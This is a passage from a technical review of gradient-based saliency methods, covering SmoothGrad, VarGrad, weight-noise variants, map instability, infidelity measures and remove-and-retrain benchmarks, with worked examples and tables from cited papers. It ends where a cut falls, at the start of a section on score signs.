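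These errors depend on different settings. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo estimate of the blurred gradient. The noise level σ alone sets the value the average converges to, and the number of copies n affects only how close the average gets to that value. Adding copies therefore can't correct for too much or too little blur, and adding noise doesn't reduce the sampling error here. Getting a standard error of 0.05 would take 5,000 copies.

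This makes the advice about 50 copies less reassuring. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so going from 50 copies to 100 removes only 29 percent of it, and a viewer would see little change even if the map had not settled. Displaying absolute values hides the error further. If a pixel's true blurred derivative is 0 and the standard error is 0.5, the displayed value will average 0.4, which looks like modest importance.

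Blurring also removes only some ripples. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes this in terms of signal processing. Taking a gradient amplifies fast variations in the output, because a ripple with frequency ω has a slope proportional to ω. Averaging over noise suppresses fast variations. Together, the two steps act as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies that depends on σ.

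For a ripple sin(ωx), the two effects multiply to ω exp(−ω²σ²/2), which is largest at ω = 1/σ, or 100 when σ = 0.01. At that noise level, the ripple in f disappears, but 0.01 sin(100x), which is no taller and five times slower, keeps a slope of ±0.61. Raising σ to 0.1 removes both. Choosing the noise level therefore means choosing which variations in the output count as signal, and Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people are tempted to pick the level whose map matches their expectations.

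### Mean squares and variances

The same noisy copies yield two other maps. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the base maps. VarGrad takes their variance, and Adebayo and colleagues define it, like SmoothGrad, for any base method. Write M_k for the score of one pixel in copy k and M̄ for the mean over the copies. Expanding the square in the variance gives

(1/n) Σ_k (M_k − M̄)² = (1/n) Σ_k M_k² − 2M̄ · (1/n) Σ_k M_k + M̄² = (1/n) Σ_k M_k² − M̄²

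because (1/n) Σ_k M_k is M̄ itself. Moving M̄² to the other side gives

SmoothGrad-Squared = VarGrad + SmoothGrad²

SmoothGrad-Squared exactly equals the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad for any number of copies, as long as the base maps keep their signs. At the border point (3, 1) of the toy network, half of the gradients are (2, 2) and half are (1, 5). SmoothGrad is (1.5, 3.5), whose squares are 2.25 and 12.25. Adding VarGrad, which is (0.25, 2.25), gives SmoothGrad-Squared, which is (2.5, 14.5).

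For the ripple function at σ = 0.01, the mean slope is 1, VarGrad is about 12.5 and SmoothGrad-Squared is about 13.5. Both are therefore almost entirely measures of the ripple, which SmoothGrad had removed. This can reverse the ranking of features. Consider

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(500x₂)

Raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 1, while changing x₂ alters it by at most 0.02. The table gives the expected scores at σ = 0.01.

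| Average over noisy copies | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed values (SmoothGrad) | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute values | 1 | 3.2 |
| Squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 1 | 12.5 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 0 | 12.5 |

Only the signed average ranks x₁ first. The other three measure how large or how variable the derivative typically is near the input. That may still be useful in a photograph, where the sign of a derivative is often uninformative. These maps also look clean, possibly because neighbouring pixels can have derivatives that fluctuate independently but are of similar typical size. Averaging the squares would then give those pixels similar scores.

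VarGrad can also be used to measure how precisely a SmoothGrad map estimates the blurred gradient, using the same noisy copies that produced the map. Dividing VarGrad by n and taking the square root gives SmoothGrad's standard error at each pixel. In the ripple example, the standard error is √(12.5/50) = 0.5.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, analysed SmoothGrad and VarGrad with Taylor series. Their surprising result about VarGrad is that it doesn't depend on the gradient at the input. A simple argument confirms this. Adding a linear function c·x to the model adds the same c to the gradient of every noisy copy, and a constant doesn't affect a variance. VarGrad therefore gives zero to every feature of a linear model, however large its weights, and zero to x₁ in the table. For weak noise and a smooth model,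 its score for feature i is approximately

σ² Σ_j (∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j)²

so it measures how quickly the derivative for i changes as the inputs change.

A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero inside every linear region. Its VarGrad scores come from copies that land in different regions, as at (3, 1), and a Taylor series at a single point cannot capture the jumps in the gradient between regions. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are not smooth and appeal to theorems that smooth functions and networks can approximate each other. They conjecture that higher derivatives are related to good explanations, since VarGrad's maps look good without the gradient. They do not test this experimentally, because the series requires too much computation for a real network.

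Their conclusion about SmoothGrad, that it "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth", is misleading. They found that SmoothGrad equals the vanilla gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, which in one dimension begins

f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

and they saw no term in it that corresponds to smoothing. But this series is the Taylor expansion of the blurred gradient, so the smoothing is in the sum. For the ripple at σ = 0.005, the successive terms multiply 5 cos(500x) by 1, −3.125, 4.88, −5.09, 3.97 and so on, and the total is the 0.044 found above. Stopping after two terms would give −2.125, a ripple more than twice the size of the original.

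Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squared gradients to signed ones because positive and negative slopes can cancel in a signed average, leaving an influential pixel with a score of zero. This is a good reason if the aim is to find every pixel the output responds to. However, the ripple function is a counterexample to a formula in their analysis, in which stronger noise suppresses fast ripples in the squared gradients as it does in SmoothGrad. The function's mean squared slope is 13.5 at both σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, because squaring makes every term positive before averaging, so the terms cannot cancel.

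### Noise in the weights

Adding noise to some inputs makes them meaningless. Akita and colleagues worked with networks that predict the properties of molecules, in which a list of numbers represents each atom's type. A slightly altered list doesn't represent any real atom, so their method, BayesGrad, varies the weights instead of the input. While computing the maps, it keeps using dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. Each random selection produces a slightly different network, and BayesGrad averages the lengths of their gradients. The theoretical justification is that these networks approximate a sample from the Bayesian posterior, the range of weights that are plausible given the training data.

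For a test with a known answer, they labelled molecules by whether each contained pyridine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. A network that learns this task should depend on the atoms in the ring. They trained 30 networks on different random sets of 1,000 molecules and measured how well each method ranked the ring's atoms above the others. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

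| Method | Mean over 30 networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.506 | 0.044 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.514 | 0.042 |
| BayesGrad | 0.544 | 0.019 |
| Both combined | 0.536 | 0.028 |

SmoothGrad's gain over the vanilla gradient is too small to distinguish from chance, given these standard deviations. BayesGrad's gain is modest but probably real, and its scores vary less than half as much across training sets, as we would expect if averaging over plausible weights removes some of the chance effects of a small training set. Adding input noise to BayesGrad didn't help.

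Bykov and colleagues' NoiseGrad multiplies each weight by its own random number, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1, and averages the maps of M such networks. It doesn't require dropout. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) derives SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad from a single smoothing operation, which can act on the input, the weights or both.

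Weights have no natural range, so Bykov and colleagues set the noise by its effect on accuracy, raising it until the network loses about 5 percent of its advantage over guessing. For a ten-class network with 95 percent accuracy, that advantage is 85 points, so the noise should lower accuracy to about 90.75 percent. In their experiments, maps improved up to roughly this point and then got worse. For FusionGrad, they suggest halving both noise levels.

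Here too, the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so a signed NoiseGrad map is the gradient of the mean output of the M altered networks. It therefore explains that ensemble rather than the original network. Bykov and colleagues describe weight noise and input noise as duals, because one moves the decision boundary and the other moves the input. But the two are not interchangeable. The ripple function has slope 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 6 at x = 0. If we treat the numbers 1, 0.01 and 500 as weights and multiply each by independent noise with mean 1, the expected slope stays at 6, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 gives 1. Weight noise can't shift the ripple sideways at x = 0, because any weight times zero is zero.

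Bykov and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits they had pasted onto unrelated photographs, so the background carried no information about the class. The table shows their averages over 256 images, with the vanilla gradient as the base method.

| Measure | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top pixels in a box around the digit | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
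| Correlation with effect of blacking out pixels | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Largest change under small perturbations (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement in locating the digit comes from averaging, whether over noisy inputs or noisy weights, and weight noise adds very little to what SmoothGrad achieves. Weight noise helps most clearly with stability. The methods' correlations with the effect of blacking out pixels differ by at most 0.03, which is small compared with the variation of about 0.15 from image to image. On ImageNet photographs, these correlations were close to zero for all four methods, from 0.02 for the vanilla gradient to 0.04 for FusionGrad.

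The gains also depend on the base method. When Bykov and colleagues repeated the digit test with GradientSHAP, which already averages over random samples, SmoothGrad lowered the share of top pixels near the digit from 0.45 to 0.42, and NoiseGrad raised it only to 0.47.

### Fitting a line instead of averaging slopes

LIME is a popular explanation method that doesn't use gradients. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, often linear, to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the scores. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME converge to the same map.

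In one dimension, the proof takes two lines. The Gaussian density satisfies p′(ε) = −ε p(ε)/σ², so integrating by parts gives

E[F′(x + ε)] = −∫ F(x + ε) p′(ε) dε = E[ε F(x + ε)]/σ²

The left-hand side is the expected value of SmoothGrad. The right-hand side is the covariance of the noise and the output divided by the variance of the noise, which is the formula for the slope of a least-squares line. So averaging a curve's slopes over Gaussian noise gives the same slope as fitting a straight line to its heights over the same noise. With several features, the same holds for each coefficient of a linear fit.

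The version of LIME in this theorem, C-LIME, draws its copies from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad, weights them all equally and fits an ordinary linear model to continuous features. Standard LIME gives nearby copies more weight, can favour models with few features and by default sorts the values of each feature into bins, so the theorem doesn't show that standard LIME maps agree with SmoothGrad. It does give another way to interpret the blurred gradient, as the best linear fit to the network's outputs over the noisy copies. It also means that someone who can query a model but not compute its gradients could estimate a SmoothGrad map from the outputs.

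The two calculations can need very different numbers of copies. Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds on this number that grow with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. In their tests of small neural networks on three datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features, the two methods agreed after about 100 copies, far fewer than the bounds require, and SmoothGrad's results stabilized with fewer copies than C-LIME's. The difference matters for an image, because an ordinary linear fit with 150,528 coefficients needs more than 150,528 copies to have a unique solution.

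With a single feature, fitting a line to the noisy copies can be more accurate than averaging their slopes. The ripple function's heights differ from a straight line by at most 0.01, but its slopes differ from the line's slope by up to 5. At σ = 0.01, a line fitted to 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the mean of 50 slopes.

### Cost in backward passes

Each noisy copy or altered network requires one backward pass with the vanilla gradient as the base method, or a full set of steps with IG. The table uses the sample sizes from the papers above.

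| Method | Samples | Backward passes, vanilla gradient | Backward passes, 50-step IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method alone | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad | 50 copies | 50 | 2,500 |
| NoiseGrad | 25–50 networks | 25–50 | 1,250–2,500 |
| BayesGrad | 100 networks | 100 | 5,000 |
| FusionGrad | 10 networks × 10 copies | 100 | 5,000 |

One set of 50 passes is enough for SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad together, since all three can be computed from a running sum of the maps and a running sum of their squares. C-LIME takes no backward passes, but it would need at least 150,529 forward passes for a 224 × 224 colour image.

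Counting backward passes understates how long NoiseGrad takes, because it draws a random number for each weight and a network usually has many more weights than inputs. Bykov and colleagues timed 100 samples of each method on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. On a GPU, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad with the vanilla gradient and twice as long with IG. On a CPU, where computing the gradients takes most of the time, the two methods took about the same time.

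## Instability across inputs, training runs and settings

A saliency map M(x, θ, h) depends on the input x, the network's trained weights θ and the method's settings h. The map is unstable if changing one of these alters it substantially while the prediction stays the same. The change may be an imperceptible edit to the input, a second training run that differs only in its random choices, or a different setting, such as the number of noisy copies. Integrated Gradients (IG) can also depend heavily on its baseline, which is another setting.

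### Small changes to the input

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes a search for images that look the same and get the same prediction but have very different maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the small network SqueezeNet, and maps from the vanilla gradient, IG and DeepLIFT. They compared pairs of maps by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels the two maps shared.

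Even random changes to the image had a large effect. Randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8 (on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255) left less than 30 percent of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000, whichever method was used. The maps were still related, since two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would share only about 2 percent of their top 1,000 pixels. Their overall shape also changed little.

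Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect. In one example, the highlights moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the predicted class stayed the same. IG was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but its maps could also be changed.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, found that a barely visible change to an image can give it almost any map. They tested the vanilla gradient, gradient × input, IG, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution on the network VGG-16. For each method, they altered 100 photographs to make each one's map resemble that of a different photograph. A picture of a dog, for instance, ended up with the map of a cat. The altered maps closely matched their targets on structural similarity (SSIM), correlation and mean squared error. All the classifications stayed the same,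 and the median change in the network's output vector was about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how much maps vary under a more ordinary disturbance than these worst cases. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1,735 photographs and compared the vanilla gradients before and after. The average rank correlation was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average was at most about 0.03. The noise is visible, but it is at the low end of what Smilkov and colleagues recommend for SmoothGrad. The maps that SmoothGrad averages may therefore be almost uncorrelated with the map of the original image.

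### Why the gradient turns

Inputs that produce the same output form a contour, and the gradient at each input is perpendicular to the contour through it. Where the contour bends sharply, a small move along it changes the gradient's direction substantially but leaves the output unchanged.

The toy network S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂) has a contour of this kind. The output is 6 at both (2.9, 1.1) and (3.1, 0.98), but the gradient is (2, 2) at the first point and (1, 5) at the second. The contour has a corner between them, at (3, 1), where the second ReLU switches on.

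Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let n(x) be the gradient divided by its length, so that only its direction matters. For two inputs p and q on the same contour,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d(p, q)

where λ_max is the contour's largest curvature near p and d(p, q) is the distance between the points measured along the contour. If the contour is a circle of radius 10, its curvature is 1/10, and moving 1 unit along it turns the gradient by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 1, the same move turns it by 57 degrees. The distance along a winding contour can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images can be far apart in the sense that matters here.

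The theorem applies to smooth networks. At the corners of a ReLU network the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no protection.

Ghorbani and colleagues describe the same cause with second derivatives. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up, which fits their finding that saliency maps were harder to disturb for small CIFAR-10 images than for ImageNet photographs. Their worked example is less convincing. It is a one-layer model, like the one in Bhusal and colleagues' proof, so changing the input can't change how it ranks pixels by the absolute value of the gradient. That ranking can change only in a model with at least two units with different weights, like the toy network.

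If sharp bends cause the instability, smoothing them should reduce it. Dombrowski and colleagues computed maps after replacing each ReLU with the softplus function, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which is a ReLU with a rounded corner. A smaller β rounds the corner more and lowers the bound on curvature in proportion. With β around 1, the maps of manipulated images returned to nearly their original form. Raising SmoothGrad's noise level had the same effect, but the softplus method takes much less computation because it needs only one backward pass. Both methods were also much more robust than unsmoothed maps to manipulations designed to account for the smoothing. However, replacing the ReLUs changes the network being explained. With β = 1, each unit returns 0.69 for an input of 0, where a ReLU would return 0, and the differences accumulate through the layers.

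Guarantees for SmoothGrad are weaker than these experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues prove that its map changes at a rate at most proportional to 1/σ², so doubling the noise level σ cuts the bound to a quarter, but the bound can still be too large to rule anything out. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) derives guarantees for how many top-ranked pixels must stay top-ranked after a small change to the input, and finds them vacuous for a rescaled SmoothGrad at the noise level and sample size that Smilkov and colleagues suggested.

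### Different training runs

Training a network involves random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the training data. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of the same network on the same data and compared their maps of each image. On ImageNette, the 30 copies of ResNet-18 had similar accuracies, from 87.4 to 89.1 percent.

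They measured agreement with a signal-to-noise ratio. For each pixel, they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its score over the 30 networks, and then

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. If every pixel scored 3 in half of the networks and −1 in the other half, the mean would be 1, the standard deviation 2 and the SNR 0.5. The table gives the results for ResNet-18.

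| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| IG | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

For most methods, the variation between networks is larger than what the networks have in common. SHAP varies most and Grad-CAM least. In a few hand-picked cases, two networks' gradients highlighted almost entirely different parts of the image.

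Grad-CAM has an advantage in this comparison because it discards negative scores. With 30 networks, maps of pure noise would have an SNR of about 0.18 if they kept their signs, but about 0.7 if negative values were set to zero. Top-layer Grad-CAM is still well above 0.7 on ResNet-18. On VGG-19, it scored only 0.82 on CIFAR-10, not much better than noise.

SmoothGrad barely changes the result for IG. This makes sense if the networks have learned different functions, since averaging over noisy copies of the image smooths each function separately and leaves the differences between them. But *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) gives proofs and experiments in which stronger smoothing makes maps less sensitive to the randomness of training. The results may differ partly because Ye smoothed the vanilla gradient, which has more fine-grained fluctuation to remove than IG.

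In a separate comparison, giving every network the same initial weights raised the SNR only from 0.69 to 0.83, so random choices during training must matter too. The architecture also had a large effect. On Fashion-MNIST, wider layers raised the SNR and additional layers lowered it, but the biggest drop came from adding ReLUs or max-pooling to a linear network.

Averaging the maps of n networks reduces the noise by a factor of √n. With 30 networks, the SNR rises by a factor of about 5.5, which takes the vanilla gradient on ImageNette from 0.59 to about 3.2. This requires 30 training runs, and the average keeps any errors that all the networks share, such as those caused by their architecture or by saturation.

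Whether this averaging is a repair depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues had in mind researchers who train a classifier to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a patient will respond to treatment. Those researchers should discount a highlight that disappears when they retrain. But averaging can mislead someone who is checking one particular network before using it, because an average over 30 networks explains the whole ensemble, as a NoiseGrad map does, and can hide a fault that only that network has. Woerl and colleagues accept that the variation doesn't make a method bad, and suggest that SHAP may vary most because it is the most specific in picking out the features each network relies on.

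### Different settings of the same method

Bansal and colleagues changed the saliency methods' settings while keeping the image and the network fixed. They tested GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of both. For SmoothGrad, they compared maps made with 50 noisy copies of the image to maps made with 100, 200, 500 and 800. The adversarially trained networks produced nearly identical maps at every sample size. The ordinary networks' maps were less consistent, even when they looked alike.

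Changing the noise level had a clearer effect. They compared maps made at σ = 0.2 with maps made at 0.1 and 0.3. The average rank correlation for the robust GoogLeNet was 2.5 times that for the ordinary one. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary network's average can't have been above 0.4. Moving from one end of the recommended range (10 to 20 percent) to the other may therefore change the ranking of the pixels substantially.

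As with the ripple function, averaging over more copies removes the differences due to sample size but not those due to noise level. A paper therefore needs to report the noise level, just as it needs to report the baseline of an IG map.

Bansal and colleagues tested how the random seed affects LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, two methods that cover or blur parts of the image instead of averaging gradients. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small region that, when blurred, destroys the prediction. Both methods gave different maps when only the seed changed. The researchers did not test SmoothGrad's seed, but two runs of SmoothGrad must also differ by their sampling error. Making the map twice with different seeds is a simple way to see how large that error is.

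Average scores over a dataset can hide this instability. Suppose the accuracy score of each image's map varies by 0.1 from seed to seed, independently of the other images. The mean over 1,735 images then varies by only 0.1/√1,735, or 0.0024, so the method looks reproducible. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern. For individual images, the standard deviation of the error in locating the object was about half the mean error for ordinary networks. In the dataset averages for LIME, changing the number of image segments moved the score on an insertion test 130 times as much as changing the seed did, presumably because the number of segments shifts many images' scores in the same direction while the effects of the seed cancel out. Someone who relies on the map of one patient's scan needs to know the variation for single images.

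They also found that using more noisy copies made an ordinary network's SmoothGrad map more like the robust network's vanilla gradient, with SSIM rising by up to about 1.4 times. They warn that this could mislead people into thinking the two networks work alike. Part of the increase may come from removing noise, since noise lowers SSIM. The rest is less surprising because SmoothGrad explains a blurred model, and blurring a classifier is one way to make it robust.

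### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

To judge whether stability comes at the expense of accuracy, we need to measure both. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the max-sensitivity of a map Φ as the furthest it moves when the input moves by at most r:

SENS(Φ, x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Their other measure, infidelity, treats the map as a prediction. If someone subtracts a change I from the input, the map predicts that the output will fall by I·Φ(x), the sum of each feature's change times its score. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over a chosen distribution of changes:

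INFD(Φ, x) = E[ (I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Suppose the only change to the toy network's input is a move from (4, 1) to (0, 0), so I = (4, 1). The gradient (1, 5) predicts a fall of 9, but the output falls by 7, so the infidelity is 4. The average gradient along the line, (0.6, 4.6), predicts a fall of 7 and has an infidelity of 0. In general, for a single change to a baseline, a map has zero infidelity exactly when multiplying it by that change gives scores that satisfy completeness.

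The best map therefore depends on the distribution of changes. Yeh and colleagues prove that the vanilla gradient is optimal for infinitesimal changes to one feature at a time, and that Shapley values are optimal for a particular way of removing random groups of features. Low infidelity is evidence for a map only if it is measured on the changes the user cares about.

The smoothing tests used 50 images per dataset. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet maps include multiplication by the input, and their infidelity measures the effect of removing square patches. The MNIST maps omit this multiplication, and their infidelity measures the effect of changes to a noisy baseline.

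| Dataset and base method | Max-sensitivity | After smoothing | Infidelity | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, IG | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, IG | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

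Smoothing greatly improved both infidelity and sensitivity on MNIST, but it didn't improve the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and barely improved infidelity on ImageNet. Yeh and colleagues nonetheless say that it improved both measures in every case. They scaled every map to length 1 before measuring sensitivity, and two unrelated maps of length 1 are about 1.41 apart. A sensitivity of 1.15 therefore means that a small change to the input can replace most of the map.

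They proved that smoothing lowers infidelity when the map varies much more between neighbouring inputs than do the output changes it is meant to predict. A special case shows why the amount of smoothing matters. Minimising infidelity is a least-squares problem, with the map's scores as the coefficients of a linear fit to the output changes. If the input changes are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best coefficients equal the expected SmoothGrad map at noise level σ, by the same argument that links SmoothGrad to C-LIME. Noise well below or above σ therefore gives a worse map for input changes of that size. Yeh and colleagues used other distributions but saw a similar pattern on MNIST. As they widened the smoothing from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose.

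### When a stable map is a better map

A map that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero and explains nothing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes the same point and warns that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. In Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet results, the most accurate map was also the least stable. The map they designed to minimise infidelity had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, and the highest sensitivity, 1.33.

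A map may also vary because the network's sensitivity to its input varies. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the vanilla gradient is correct at both the original and the altered image, and that the network itself is fragile. If so, smoothing the map would hide real information about the network's sensitivity.

Papers disagree about whether smoothing reduces faithfulness partly because they measure faithfulness differently. Ye finds that it does, and more so as the noise level rises, but measures faithfulness by how close the smoothed map stays to the vanilla gradient, so any smoothing counts as a loss. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, likewise argue that methods such as Grad-CAM get smooth maps by explaining a surrogate model, and they measure the resulting "explanation gap". Yeh and colleagues compare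 the map with the network's outputs after substantial changes to the input, a measure on which some smoothing can improve faithfulness.

An example from their appendix illustrates both standards. For a > b, let k be a − b rounded down to a whole number. The function is f = a − k/2 when k is even and f = b + (k + 1)/2 when k is odd. It is continuous, but its gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in bands. At (20, 11.9), the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that raising b by 4 has no effect. At (20, 12.1), it is (0, 1), which implies that the same change raises the output by 4. The output rises by 2 from both points, as predicted by the heavily smoothed map, which is about (½, ½).

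The two inputs are almost the same and so are the effects of raising b by 4, so predictions of 0 and 4 can't both be right. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if a map's predictions vary more between neighbouring inputs than the actual output changes do, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. This kind of instability counts against a map as an attribution. But if b rises by only 0.01, the output stays the same at the first point and rises by 0.01 at the second, as the two gradients predict. The unstable map therefore measures sensitivity correctly, while the smoothed one does not.

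## Testing accuracy by removing pixels and by planting the answer

A stable map can still be wrong, so researchers also measure accuracy. The most common tests are deletion and insertion, which several of the comparisons above used. Deletion replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, a few percent at a time, and insertion adds them to a blank or blurred image. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under the curve of the class score, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

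The toy network S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂) outputs 7 at (4, 1). Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output to 0, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to 2, so a deletion test favours a map that ranks x₁ first. Gradient × input (4 for x₁, 5 for x₂) and IG (2.4 and 4.6) both rank x₂ first. They score badly because the test removes one feature while the other keeps its full value, whereas IG shrinks both together. A deletion test therefore measures importance in its own way, and a map can do badly on it and still describe the network correctly.

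A more serious problem is that a photograph with grey holes is unlike the training data, so the class score may fall just because the network handles strange images badly. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms instead of experiments. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 image classifier was 76.68 percent accurate on ImageNet. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

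Deletion and insertion without retraining remain in wide use. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two curves as the operational test of faithfulness. Its methods search for sets of image regions that give a high class score when the rest of the image is masked. On one network, a CLIP ViT-L/14, this raised the insertion score of an earlier search method from 0.8431 to 0.8679. These tests have the advantage of using the same network that the map is supposed to explain. But when a search optimises the score on masked images and the result is then tested on masked images, the test can't show whether the masking itself produced the result.

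### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues' solution, Remove And Retrain (ROAR), makes the damage familiar to the network:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
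4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies. The lower the average, the better the map found the information that classification needs.

They applied this to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). Two of the rankings, a random one and a Sobel filter that marks edges in the photograph, were controls that ignore the network. They also ran a matching experiment that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Together, the two experiments used 540 damaged datasets and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 training runs.

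The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after retraining with 90 percent of the pixels removed.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edges | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Vanilla gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| IG | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
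| SmoothGrad of IG | 69.77 | 64.54 | 82.90 |
| SmoothGrad of Guided Backpropagation | 64.93 | 47.71 | 69.19 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradient | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of IG | 29.41 | 14.93 | 27.81 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of Guided Backpropagation | 15.53 | 5.21 | 24.95 |
| VarGrad of gradient | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |
| VarGrad of IG | 25.25 | 16.43 | 25.15 |
| VarGrad of Guided Backpropagation | 14.93 | 5.20 | 23.88 |

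All three base methods did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad applied to the vanilla gradient did worse than the gradient alone. Accuracy was still 65.02 percent on Birdsnap and 83.14 percent on Food-101, within two points of the accuracy on undamaged images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed far more information than random removal did, whichever base method they used.

Hooker and colleagues say that the base methods did worse than random at every level of removal, but their figures include exceptions. On Birdsnap, the model's accuracy was 58.47 percent after removing the 10 percent of pixels ranked highest by Guided Backpropagation, and 60.11 percent after removing 10 percent at random. SmoothGrad improved Guided Backpropagation at 90 percent removal on all three datasets but made IG worse on all three.

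### How much depends on the sign

A map with meaningless scores should do about as well as random removal, so it is odd that a map can do so much worse. The sign of the scores seems to be part of the explanation. ROAR ranked the raw scores, so pixels with large negative scores came last, and removing the top 90 percent left those pixels in the image. The experiment that kept the top-ranked pixels lets us compare the two ends of each ranking. These are the Birdsnap accuracies, in percent, with 10 percent of the pixels left.

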